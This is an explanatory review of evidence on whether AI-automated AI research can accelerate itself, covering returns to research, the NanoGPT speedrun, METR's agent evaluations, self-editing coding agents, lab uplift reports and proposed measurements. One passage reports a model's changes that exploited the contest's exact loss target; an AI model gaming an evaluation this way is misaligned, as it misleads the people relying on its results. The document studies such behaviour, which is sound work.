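Forethought expects data problems to slow an explosion but not to prevent it. AI can produce better examples by thinking for longer, and it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Forethought also argues that the difficulty is about the same at every step, so even if each step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, it can still be faster than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

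This is a good answer if lack of data raises the research effort needed for each improvement by a constant percentage, because r then stays the same. But poorer data could also mean fewer doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If two thirds of past progress came from data, and that part became half as responsive to research, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.8 and growth would slow. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant percentage, but no measurements.

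Better data could also be easier for AI to find than better theories. Patel and Han credit the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that many past improvements in data were of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. That would speed up the search but would not enlarge the supply of human writing.

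### The time each round takes

Each round of improvement takes time, even with unlimited labour and data. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to get from an AI system to the improved successor it helps to build. Some of this time is unavoidable because many calculations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. Extra chips let a laboratory carry out more runs at once, but they can shorten each run only up to a point.

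The usual growth equations omit this delay because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord shows why the delay matters with a thought experiment in which digital researchers keep doubling the speed of their own computers. In an early version by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed exceeds any finite limit within four years.

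Ord proves that a loop of this kind reaches a finite-time singularity only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the gains from those generations add up to more than any bound. A minimum generation time rules out the first condition. Only a finite number of generations can then happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

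In the table, no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months.

| Years | Speed with no minimum time | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Beyond every bound | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |

With the minimum, growth eventually becomes exponential, and speed rises 16-fold each year. If each round also brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth could outpace any exponential without ever reaching a singularity.

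The generation time can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. If successive rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time still grows without limit.

The theorem describes the very long run and is a poor guide to speed. In one of Ord's examples, which has no singularity, the rounds shorten in just this way, and each multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of the current capability. Capability starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year, 8 after 18 months, 2,048 after 22 months and a 620-digit number after 25 months. In another example, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, but round n adds only 1/n to capability. This process reaches a singularity after about 100 years, but in the first ten years capability rises only from 1 to about 11.

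The minimum time for each round of improvement depends on which part of AI development is improving. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology and months to develop better training methods, but only seconds to improve some of the software around a model. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably soon run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

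Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened the generation time, continue exponentially once that time could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some limit on its capability. The exponential phase could still be extremely fast. Even if automation only made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

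### What could lift the limits

The stock of computers may not stay fixed, because better AI can earn more revenue, which buys more chips for training and experiments. In the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the strengths of such loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 and a revenue loop with a strength of 0.4 would each slow down alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 is enough for growth to accelerate. The revenue loop can run on a single AI company's revenue, so it can begin long before AI greatly affects the whole economy.

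Davidson and colleagues combined economic feedback with feedback between fields of research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Minimum generation times would prevent the singularity itself, but the simulation shows how a small amount of automation elsewhere could support the software loop.

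These wider loops also take longer, because people have to build chip factories, power stations and data centres. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, but it is reasonable that the slower loops are rated more likely to accelerate. Better software requires a constant supply of new ideas, while a company can produce more chips by building another factory of the same kind.

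Experiments could also need less chip time. Lambert agrees that AI is already helping engineers get more work out of their chips, which allows more experiments. This gain is limited because chips that do useful work half the time can at most double their output. Faster chips would help by shortening each experiment.

A new method could also start a new learning curve, as the Transformer did in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer, and they suggest that future progress may also depend on rare discoveries. Lambert doubts that current AI systems will make such discoveries, because he expects AI to be much better at improving existing methods than at replacing them. To keep growth accelerating this way, AI would have to find methods that start new curves at ever shorter intervals or with ever larger advantages.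 None of the innovations after the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues examined, up to 2023, brought a gain of similar size.

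## What happens when AI works on AI

Most estimates of the returns to research, r, come from years when people did nearly all the work. AI systems now do part of AI research themselves, so researchers can directly check whether each round of AI work brings a smaller, equal or larger gain than the last. The most detailed public record comes from a contest in which people spent about a year and a half speeding up one small program before AI agents joined.

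### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every contestant uses the same eight graphics processors, and the model has to reach a set loss on a fixed sample of web text. Contestants can change nearly everything else, and each starts from the code of the current record. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

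In April 2026, METR traced the ideas behind all 77 records. Ideas that contestants took straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they adapted sped it up by another factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented during the contest by a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention. This was Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers of much larger models later adopted. A third of the later records came from inventions, because by then the contestants had less published research left to borrow from.

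METR estimated in July 2026 how much work the records had taken. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% speed-up. METR then used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and related discussion, and raised the estimates by 58% because the model's figures for those six were too low. By April 2026, contestants had put in about 1,650 hours, worth roughly $250,000 at $150 an hour.

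The first $50,000 of this work bought most of the speed-up, at about $200 per 1%. After that, each further 1% cost about $2,500. The sceptics would expect that twelvefold rise. Imported ideas took about two hours of work per 1% gained, and invented ones took about eight times as long.

But the cost of each 1% gain then stopped rising, and stayed roughly constant as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. A constant percentage gain per unit of effort is compounding in the strict sense, which records of practice and production hardly ever show. If speed had followed a power law from the start of the contest, a 1% gain would have become about five times as expensive over this period, because total effort grew from $50,000 to $250,000.

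The two contributors thought the effort required stayed constant because their tools and intuitions kept improving, which roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Effort was steady over only about one doubling of speed, and the language model's estimates agreed only weakly with what the contributors remembered.

The contest also can't show whether r is above 1. If we count only the work done in the contest, total effort grew fivefold in the later period while speed grew 2.3-fold, which gives a learning exponent of about 0.5. But the contestants also relied on earlier research by other people. If that research was worth another $1 million of effort, total effort grew by only 19% for the same speed-up, and the exponent is nearly 5.

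### Expenditure horizons

METR proposed comparing agents with people by the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a human expert would improve a program by the same amount. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. The measure works only while agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. Once an agent's returns diminish no faster than a person's, their curves of improvement against spending may never cross, and AI can then do that kind of research by itself.

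METR tested six models on record number 78, from March 2026, which took about 86 seconds to train. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments on 32 graphics processors. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. People would have gained nearly 4% for the same $10,000, at $2,500 for each 1%.

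The newer models kept finding improvements as they spent more, but each doubling of the budget brought about the same gain. Going from $2,000 to $4,000 therefore helped roughly as much as going from $200 to $400, though it cost ten times as much.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and would have accepted only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the program, most of them new combinations of a few settings, which the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes exploited the contest's exact target, such as one that stopped training part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the goal. But GPT-5.5 also measured where the program was losing time and rewrote how it loads data, which the maintainer thought was the best idea among the changes.

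The horizons depend heavily on how much human work costs, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a further 1% | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes the horizons by a factor of about 60 to 120, so the horizons are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an agent is worth. The agents were expensive partly because METR's set-up encouraged them to run many experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects that a better set-up would make the agents cheaper but would probably not raise the largest speed-up they can find.

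### The apple-picking model

Running an AI agent twice does not bring twice the gain, even if the agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. The agent is like a robot that picks faster than a person for the same money but can reach only the low branches, so a second robot of the same height has little left to pick.

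In their model, the share of apples still on the tree is

q × e^(−ux − vy) + (1 − q) × e^(−ux)

Here q is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x and y are spending on people and on agents, and u and v are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

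Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the apples and find those ten times as fast as people do for the same money.

| Budget | Share picked by people alone | Share picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 19% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 26% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 30% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 30% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 30% |

With u set at 0.1 and v at 1 for each $1,000, the expenditure horizon is about $3,400. The best plan is to spend the first $1,350 on agents and the rest on people, because by then the low apples are scarce enough that people find more apples per dollar than agents do.

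In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI brings a single jump in progress, whereas most other models of AI research predict that better AI permanently raises the rate of progress, by speeding people up or replacing them. Once the agents have picked the apples they can reach, people go on removing the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before. Progress might still look smooth from outside, because companies release new models often and each human discovery can put more improvements within the agents' reach.

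Cunningham and Shetty give examples of agents finding easy improvements. In the speedrun, Muon cut training time by 21%, but the gains they list from agents were 1.2% for replacing slow loops with library calls and 0.9% for merging two operations. In AlgoTune, a set of tasks in speeding up numerical programs, an agent achieved one of the largest gains, 142-fold, by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a fast mathematics library.

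The evidence that agents find only shallow ideas is weak. METR counted four records by April 2026 that credited an AI system, each alongside a human contributor, and none came from a deep idea. But most of the recent human records were also small improvements, so four cases are too few to show a difference. One of the four systems, Station, discovered that one of the program's settings had no effect, a fault that people had missed for months.

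In METR's runs, the agents' gains came early and then slowed sharply, as in the model. The newest AI models fit this pattern less well because they were still improving slowly instead of reaching a limit. The model also leaves out people working with AI, which may be how agents currently contribute most.

The apple-picking model allows self-sustaining acceleration if the apples are improvements to AI itself, so that each apple makes the next robot taller. Whether this happens depends on how many more apples a slightly taller robot can reach and how much height those apples add to the next robot. If an extra centimetre of reach adds 1.2 centimetres to the next generation, the following generations gain 1.44 and 1.73 centimetres, and the gains keep growing. If it adds only 0.8, the following gains are 0.64 and 0.51, and the total gain, including the first centimetre, never exceeds five centimetres.

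Cunningham and Shetty put the same condition in terms of time horizons. Growth is explosive if each doubling of an agent's time horizon lets it improve the next generation by more than one doubling. As horizons lengthen, growth may take off where easy improvements are plentiful and stall where they are scarce. On the speedrun, the agents' reach grew from nothing for GPT-5 to $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. But the newer models owe much to human researchers and additional computing power, so we can't tell from this increase how much one generation of agents adds to the next.

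### Systems that rewrite code and training recipes

An AI system can improve another program, or itself, without becoming any better at finding improvements. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* separates what changes from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. If the improver stays the same, it is searching a fixed tree of possible changes, and its gains should shrink as it uses up the easy improvements. The gains can keep growing only if the improver gets better.

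The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, and that agent proposes a change to itself. The system tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent never changed, so the whole gain came from better tools and procedures, such as more precise ways of editing files.

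Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original, unimproved agent made all the changes. That version reached about 40%, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from searching with a fixed improver, and the other third from the improver getting better. This is some of the most direct evidence that a system can improve its ability to improve, but it rests on very few runs. The effect was also modest, with the score rising by less than half a percentage point per round on average, and the gains from better tools are limited when the language model is fixed.

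AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, applies a similar search to other programs. Gemini language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Cunningham and Shetty report that AlphaEvolve made one important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide through better scheduling. The first result is a form of self-improvement, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, but the effect is small. Google put the reduction in Gemini's total training time at only 1%. For the gains to compound, AlphaEvolve would have to find at least another 1% in each later round, in software it had already searched.

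The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a simpler system, autoresearch, in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes, and keeps the change if the loss falls. In two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, or one in 35. Together, those 20 cut the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an average of around 0.6% each. They also worked on a larger model than the one the agent had used, so it had not merely tuned the code to a single test.

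Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand, but said the agent made real improvements that he had missed. Most of them were changes to settings, though, and he found the agent cautious with open-ended ideas. The small model that the agent was improving was not used in the search, so after two days the agent was no better at research than at the start. The 11% was a one-off gain, and a second run by the same agent would probably find less.

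TTT-Discover, from January 2026, continues to train the language model on the problem it is trying to solve, so the improver itself changes as it works. It made a calculation used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, more than 15% faster than the best human version. The calculation's designers thought the system had taken an approach similar to that of the best human programmers but carried it out better. The system became better at improving one program, but it starts again with each new problem, so its gains do not accumulate across problems.

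### Research tasks at OpenAI

Agents inside the laboratories work on much more than single programs, and the companies have begun to publish how much they do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that agents worked fewer hours than the research staff until June. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday.

Agents have also become more reliable. In October, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. By Amdahl's law, the tasks at which agents fail limit the overall speed-up.

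People also steer much of the work that succeeds. In the September report, OpenAI found that researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. But agents had become so good at solving technical problems that one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers.

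The success rate doubled between March and October, but this is little evidence of gains per unit of effort, because spending also rose steeply. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August (at list prices) and $2,400 in October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day. As the agents improved, researchers may also have given them harder tasks, in which case the success rate understates the progress.

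Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, points out that, by OpenAI's measures, code per contributor grew about eightfold, roughly in line with AI use, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that this counts against reports of a large speed-up at Anthropic, because the two companies' models are similarly capable and should have similar effects.

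The argument has some force, since experiments are closer to research progress than lines of code. But computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run, and they may be choosing better ones. OpenAI also warned against the opposite mistake in September, when experiments per researcher had reached a record high but so had the computing power available for them.

### From more code to more research

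Anthropic reported a similar rise in code in its 2026 post on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this increase to estimate the effect on research. If a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he tried.

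Eight times as much code could produce a much smaller gain in research. If coding and all other work matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and researchers do as much of the other work as before, research output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The weak point is the assumption that a line of code represents as much useful work as it did in 2024. It may now represent less, because AI systems can easily produce long programs. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

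Evidence from outside the laboratories suggests a weaker link between code and finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September. Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures describe the same programmers, each 1% increase in coding activity brought roughly 0.25% more releases. At that rate, eight times as much code would give only about 1.7 times as many releases.

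That figure is at best a rough guide to AI research. A company that releases software has to wait for testing, approval and customers, while a researcher can use a new tool the same day. A count of releases also gives a small update the same weight as a major one. But the study is a good reason to distrust any estimate of research progress that starts from the amount of code, including Kwa's.

### What staff believe, and what experiments can show

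In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported smaller benefits, with median estimates that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Speed can increase more than value if people spend the time they save on less important tasks.

The survey's respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. Their answers imply that this multiplier grew 54% in the first year and would grow more slowly, by 25%, in the second.

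However, people are poor judges of their own speed. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the 2026 survey, perhaps because they knew about this result. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its risk report of February 2026, saying that the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

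A new experiment would be better evidence than a survey, but METR (2026) found that it could no longer run one reliably. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate its effect. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR still thinks AI tools probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than before.

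### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled, and it avoids some of these problems because it focuses mainly on the models themselves. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining results for released and unreleased models and records of computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, but the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

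METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models.

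The result was higher than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that Anthropic's estimate six weeks earlier was at least 1.5. These figures came from different methods, so the rise from 1.5 to 2 is not evidence that the speed-up grew by a third in six weeks.

A doubled pace could come from either a single burst from a better generation of agents, as in the apple-picking model, or a self-sustaining loop. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz says the evidence Anthropic redacted included the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

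## What evidence would show self-sustaining acceleration

A few more years of fast progress would not show whether the acceleration at Anthropic is self-sustaining. Developers keep adding chips, money and staff, which speed up progress even if AI does not help with AI research. A feedback loop that had only just become self-sustaining would also be hard to recognise, because at first its effects would barely differ from ordinary growth.

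### The reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one in epidemiology. For a disease, this is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, but the count of new cases doesn't show which is happening. A city can have thousands of cases a week because travellers keep bringing the disease in, even though each case leads to less than one other on average. Another city may have only a dozen cases and look safe, even though each case leads to 1.1 others.

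In AI research, improvements take the place of infections, and new chips and staff take the place of the travellers. Each improvement makes later research more productive but also leaves harder problems behind. Burtsev's number compares the two effects:

reproduction number = (research gain × share of the gain that reaches the next model) ÷ added difficulty

Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that gain survives testing and gets into the next model. If the remaining problems are 5% harder, the reproduction number is 6 divided by 5, or 1.2. If 40% of the gain survives, the reproduction number is 0.8. On a power-law learning curve, this number equals bm, the learning exponent times the reinvestment exponent, so Burtsev's threshold is the familiar one. His model adds the share of each gain that is lost and the delay before the rest takes effect.

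Crossing the threshold can be very hard to detect. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year, that r is 1, and that a better model takes half a year to speed up research. Under Burtsev's equations, after one year the growth rate would rise to about 3.2-fold a year if the reproduction number were 1.1, and fall to about 2.8-fold if it were 0.9. Nobody measures efficiency accurately enough to distinguish these rates. But adding enough chips and staff to make efficiency triple every six months would raise growth to ninefold a year without changing the reproduction number.

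Burtsev's simulations also show that the threshold matters less for speed than its name suggests. Without feedback, his simulated developers reach human-level AI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With feedback so weak that the reproduction number never exceeds about 0.2, they need 21 and 74 years. When the number peaks at about 1.06, they need 13 and 25 years, even though it falls back below 1 well before they reach human-level AI. These times are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback and Burtsev chose values to illustrate different cases. But they show that a feedback loop can be important without sustaining itself, and can also sustain itself for a while and then stop.

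Measuring a single company could also give the wrong answer. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's published ideas, tools and former employees. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

### A threshold of 15% per ECI point

The fullest attempt to put numbers into such a condition is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three elasticities:

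returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first is r. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when the best model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the economists use to measure capability. The third is the number of ECI points that developers gain when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The product of the second and third is m.

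For r, the economists use a value of 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third elasticity they use 6.5, which they take from the relationship between ECI scores and training compute. The condition then becomes

1 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

so each ECI point must add more than about 15% to research effort. Doubling efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points, and at 15% a point this roughly doubles research effort. With r at 1, doubled effort is just enough to make the next doubling of efficiency arrive on schedule.

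Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. By this test, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The economists then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gain averages about 9% a point, well below the threshold. An average of 15% a point would have required a nearly 12-fold gain.

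The economists think even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, which tend to be too high. It also describes staff using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead belongs to a different model. And it covers only human work, although research also needs chips. If labour counts for a third of research effort, roughly its share of the cost of training leading models, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point.

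### Why the average may hide a rise

The gain from the latest point can differ widely from the average over all 16. If the gain per point started at zero and rose steadily to give an average of 9%, the latest point would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. If productivity had doubled instead of quadrupled, the average would be 4% and the latest gain about 9%.

There are signs of such a rise. The economists note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of how well Claude models and human researchers choose what to try next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents internally grew 100-fold in the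 six months to July 2026. It probably wouldn't have made such a large increase unless it expected the agents to be more useful, although the share could still be small if it started out tiny.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's findings at Anthropic that each ECI point must recently have added more to research than the one before. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that the doubled pace understates how much research itself has sped up, because AI assistance doesn't supply more chips or data. For example, if chips and software each used to account for half of progress, software progress would have to triple to double the total.

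If research tripled over 16 ECI points, the average increase would be only 7% per point. But if nearly all of the increase came in the last six points, the recent increase would be 18% per point. The timing of the gain therefore matters as much as its size, and the public evidence does not establish the timing.

The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. The table changes one assumption at a time.

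| Assumption | Research effort each ECI point must add |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 15% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, as one study found for small models | 42% |
| A gain in efficiency adds half as many ECI points | 31% |

All of these growth rates come from published estimates, and at 7% the loop would already be self-sustaining. The last row matters because the figure of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as much as more training compute does. If many of these algorithms help only when developers also train larger models, the true figure is lower.

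Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 15% threshold is much more useful as a target for measurement than as evidence that the loop has not yet become self-sustaining.

### Measurements that would decide

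Better data could replace most of these guesses, starting with efficiency progress, the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations. *What Improves, Who Drives It* recommends studying gains across generations together with the time and resources they required, since a larger gain is weak evidence of acceleration if it also required far more of either.

| Measurement | If growth is slowing | If growth sustains itself | Who could make it |
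|---|---|---|---|
| Research by successive models on a fixed stock of chips | Each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last | Each doubling takes less time | Laboratories, with outside checks |
| Randomised trials of newer against older models | Each ECI point adds less than about 15% to research | Each point adds more, and the figure holds up | Laboratories with METR or universities |
| Shares of research spending | AI's share levels off, or rises without faster progress | AI's share keeps rising and progress speeds up on a flat budget | Laboratories, auditors or governments |
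| Efficiency gains at several scales | Gains appear mainly in ever larger models | Gains continue at a fixed scale | Universities for small models, laboratories for large ones |
| Length of the development cycle | Cycles stop shortening and gains per cycle shrink | Cycles shorten or gains per cycle grow | Laboratories |

A laboratory could set aside a fixed cluster of chips and a fixed team, let one model improve the training software, use the improved software to train a successor, and repeat. Each model must start from the current best software so that it doesn't rediscover improvements its predecessors already made.

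METR's review of ways to compare agents notes that a score at one budget is misleading if some agents keep improving as they spend more. Comparing what agents spend to reach a fixed score avoids this problem. It also works once AI beats people at every budget, when the expenditure horizon no longer exists. If people need $10,000 for an improvement that one model finds for $5,000 and its successor for $1,000, the successor's cost is a fifth of the earlier model's. The costs should include experiments as well as running the agents.

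Researchers could run randomised trials in which some teams use a new model and others use an older one. Programmers would have less reason to refuse to take part, as many did in METR's latest trial, because every team would have some AI.

Comparing models one ECI point apart would be a poor choice, since no realistic trial could distinguish a 15% gain in research productivity from a 9% gain. Over ten points, however, a gain of 15% per point would make research about four times as productive, while 9% per point would make it about 2.4 times as productive.

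One trial would not be enough. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed METR's 2025 experiment, assuming that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeated trials could give results anywhere from −55% to +193%, so the original result was compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns.

**Spending shares.** If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share it devotes to an input shows how much that input adds to research at the margin. The economists therefore propose another way to estimate how much research effort responds to capability, which is to multiply the share spent on running AI researchers by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one. Older studies suggest that a one-point gain on the ECI is worth 15% to 30% more copies. At those values,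 the estimate would reach the 15% threshold only if running AI researchers took up at least half of all research spending.

No laboratory publishes that share. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies and independent organisations track how research spending divides between capital and labour and how researchers spend their time, and that governments support the effort.

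The economists also suggest a cheap survey that asks research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But doubling is too small a change to reveal much about whether chips are a bottleneck. If researchers and chips matter equally, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.33 when chips are a bottleneck (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and by 1.41 when they are not (an elasticity of 1). With ten times the researchers, the figures are 1.8 and 3.2, which managers might be able to tell apart.

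**Several scales**

Many past gains in efficiency depended on training larger models. The economists note, however, that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to have more chips every year and had little reason to look for others. AI researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that work at that scale, as university laboratories do now. Past data cannot show how many such methods exist, so someone would have to search for them.

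**Cycle length.** In Burtsev's model, an extra gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however fast the research runs. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, it could at most quadruple in a year. A cycle runs from when a model starts helping with research to when a successor containing the resulting improvements does the same. Release dates are a poor guide to its length, because a company can release models more often without shortening the cycle.

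Acceleration could also be confined to a narrow set of abilities. The economists distinguish the skills that improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. A loop could sustain itself on the first kind alone, in which case AI would improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work that is harder to check. Researchers should therefore measure the loop by research output and test separately whether the gains extend to other work.

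Nearly all of these measurements need the laboratories' cooperation, which is a weakness. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment, redacted parts of it because rivals might learn from the evidence, and was about to offer its stock to the public. A company selling stock has a reason to welcome evidence that its progress is speeding up, though this doesn't make the finding wrong. Laboratories could publish growth rates and shares of spending with less risk, since these would reveal much less to rivals than training methods would.

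### Why a short record is not enough

The shape of the capability curve is not a good substitute for these measurements. Suppose three research programmes differ only in r. Each runs on fixed computing power and doubles its software efficiency in the first year.

| Years | Slowing growth (r = 0.8) | Exponential growth (r = 1) | Accelerating growth (r = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.5 |
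| 3 | 6.0 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 183 |
| 7 | 29 | 128 | about 137,000 |

After two years, the slowing and accelerating programmes are within about 12% of the exponential one. Even after three years, a 1.5-fold measurement error could hide the difference. By the seventh year the difference would be obvious, but the accelerating programme would be only months from the point where its equation breaks down. Real records are harder to interpret because chips, staff and spending grow at the same time.

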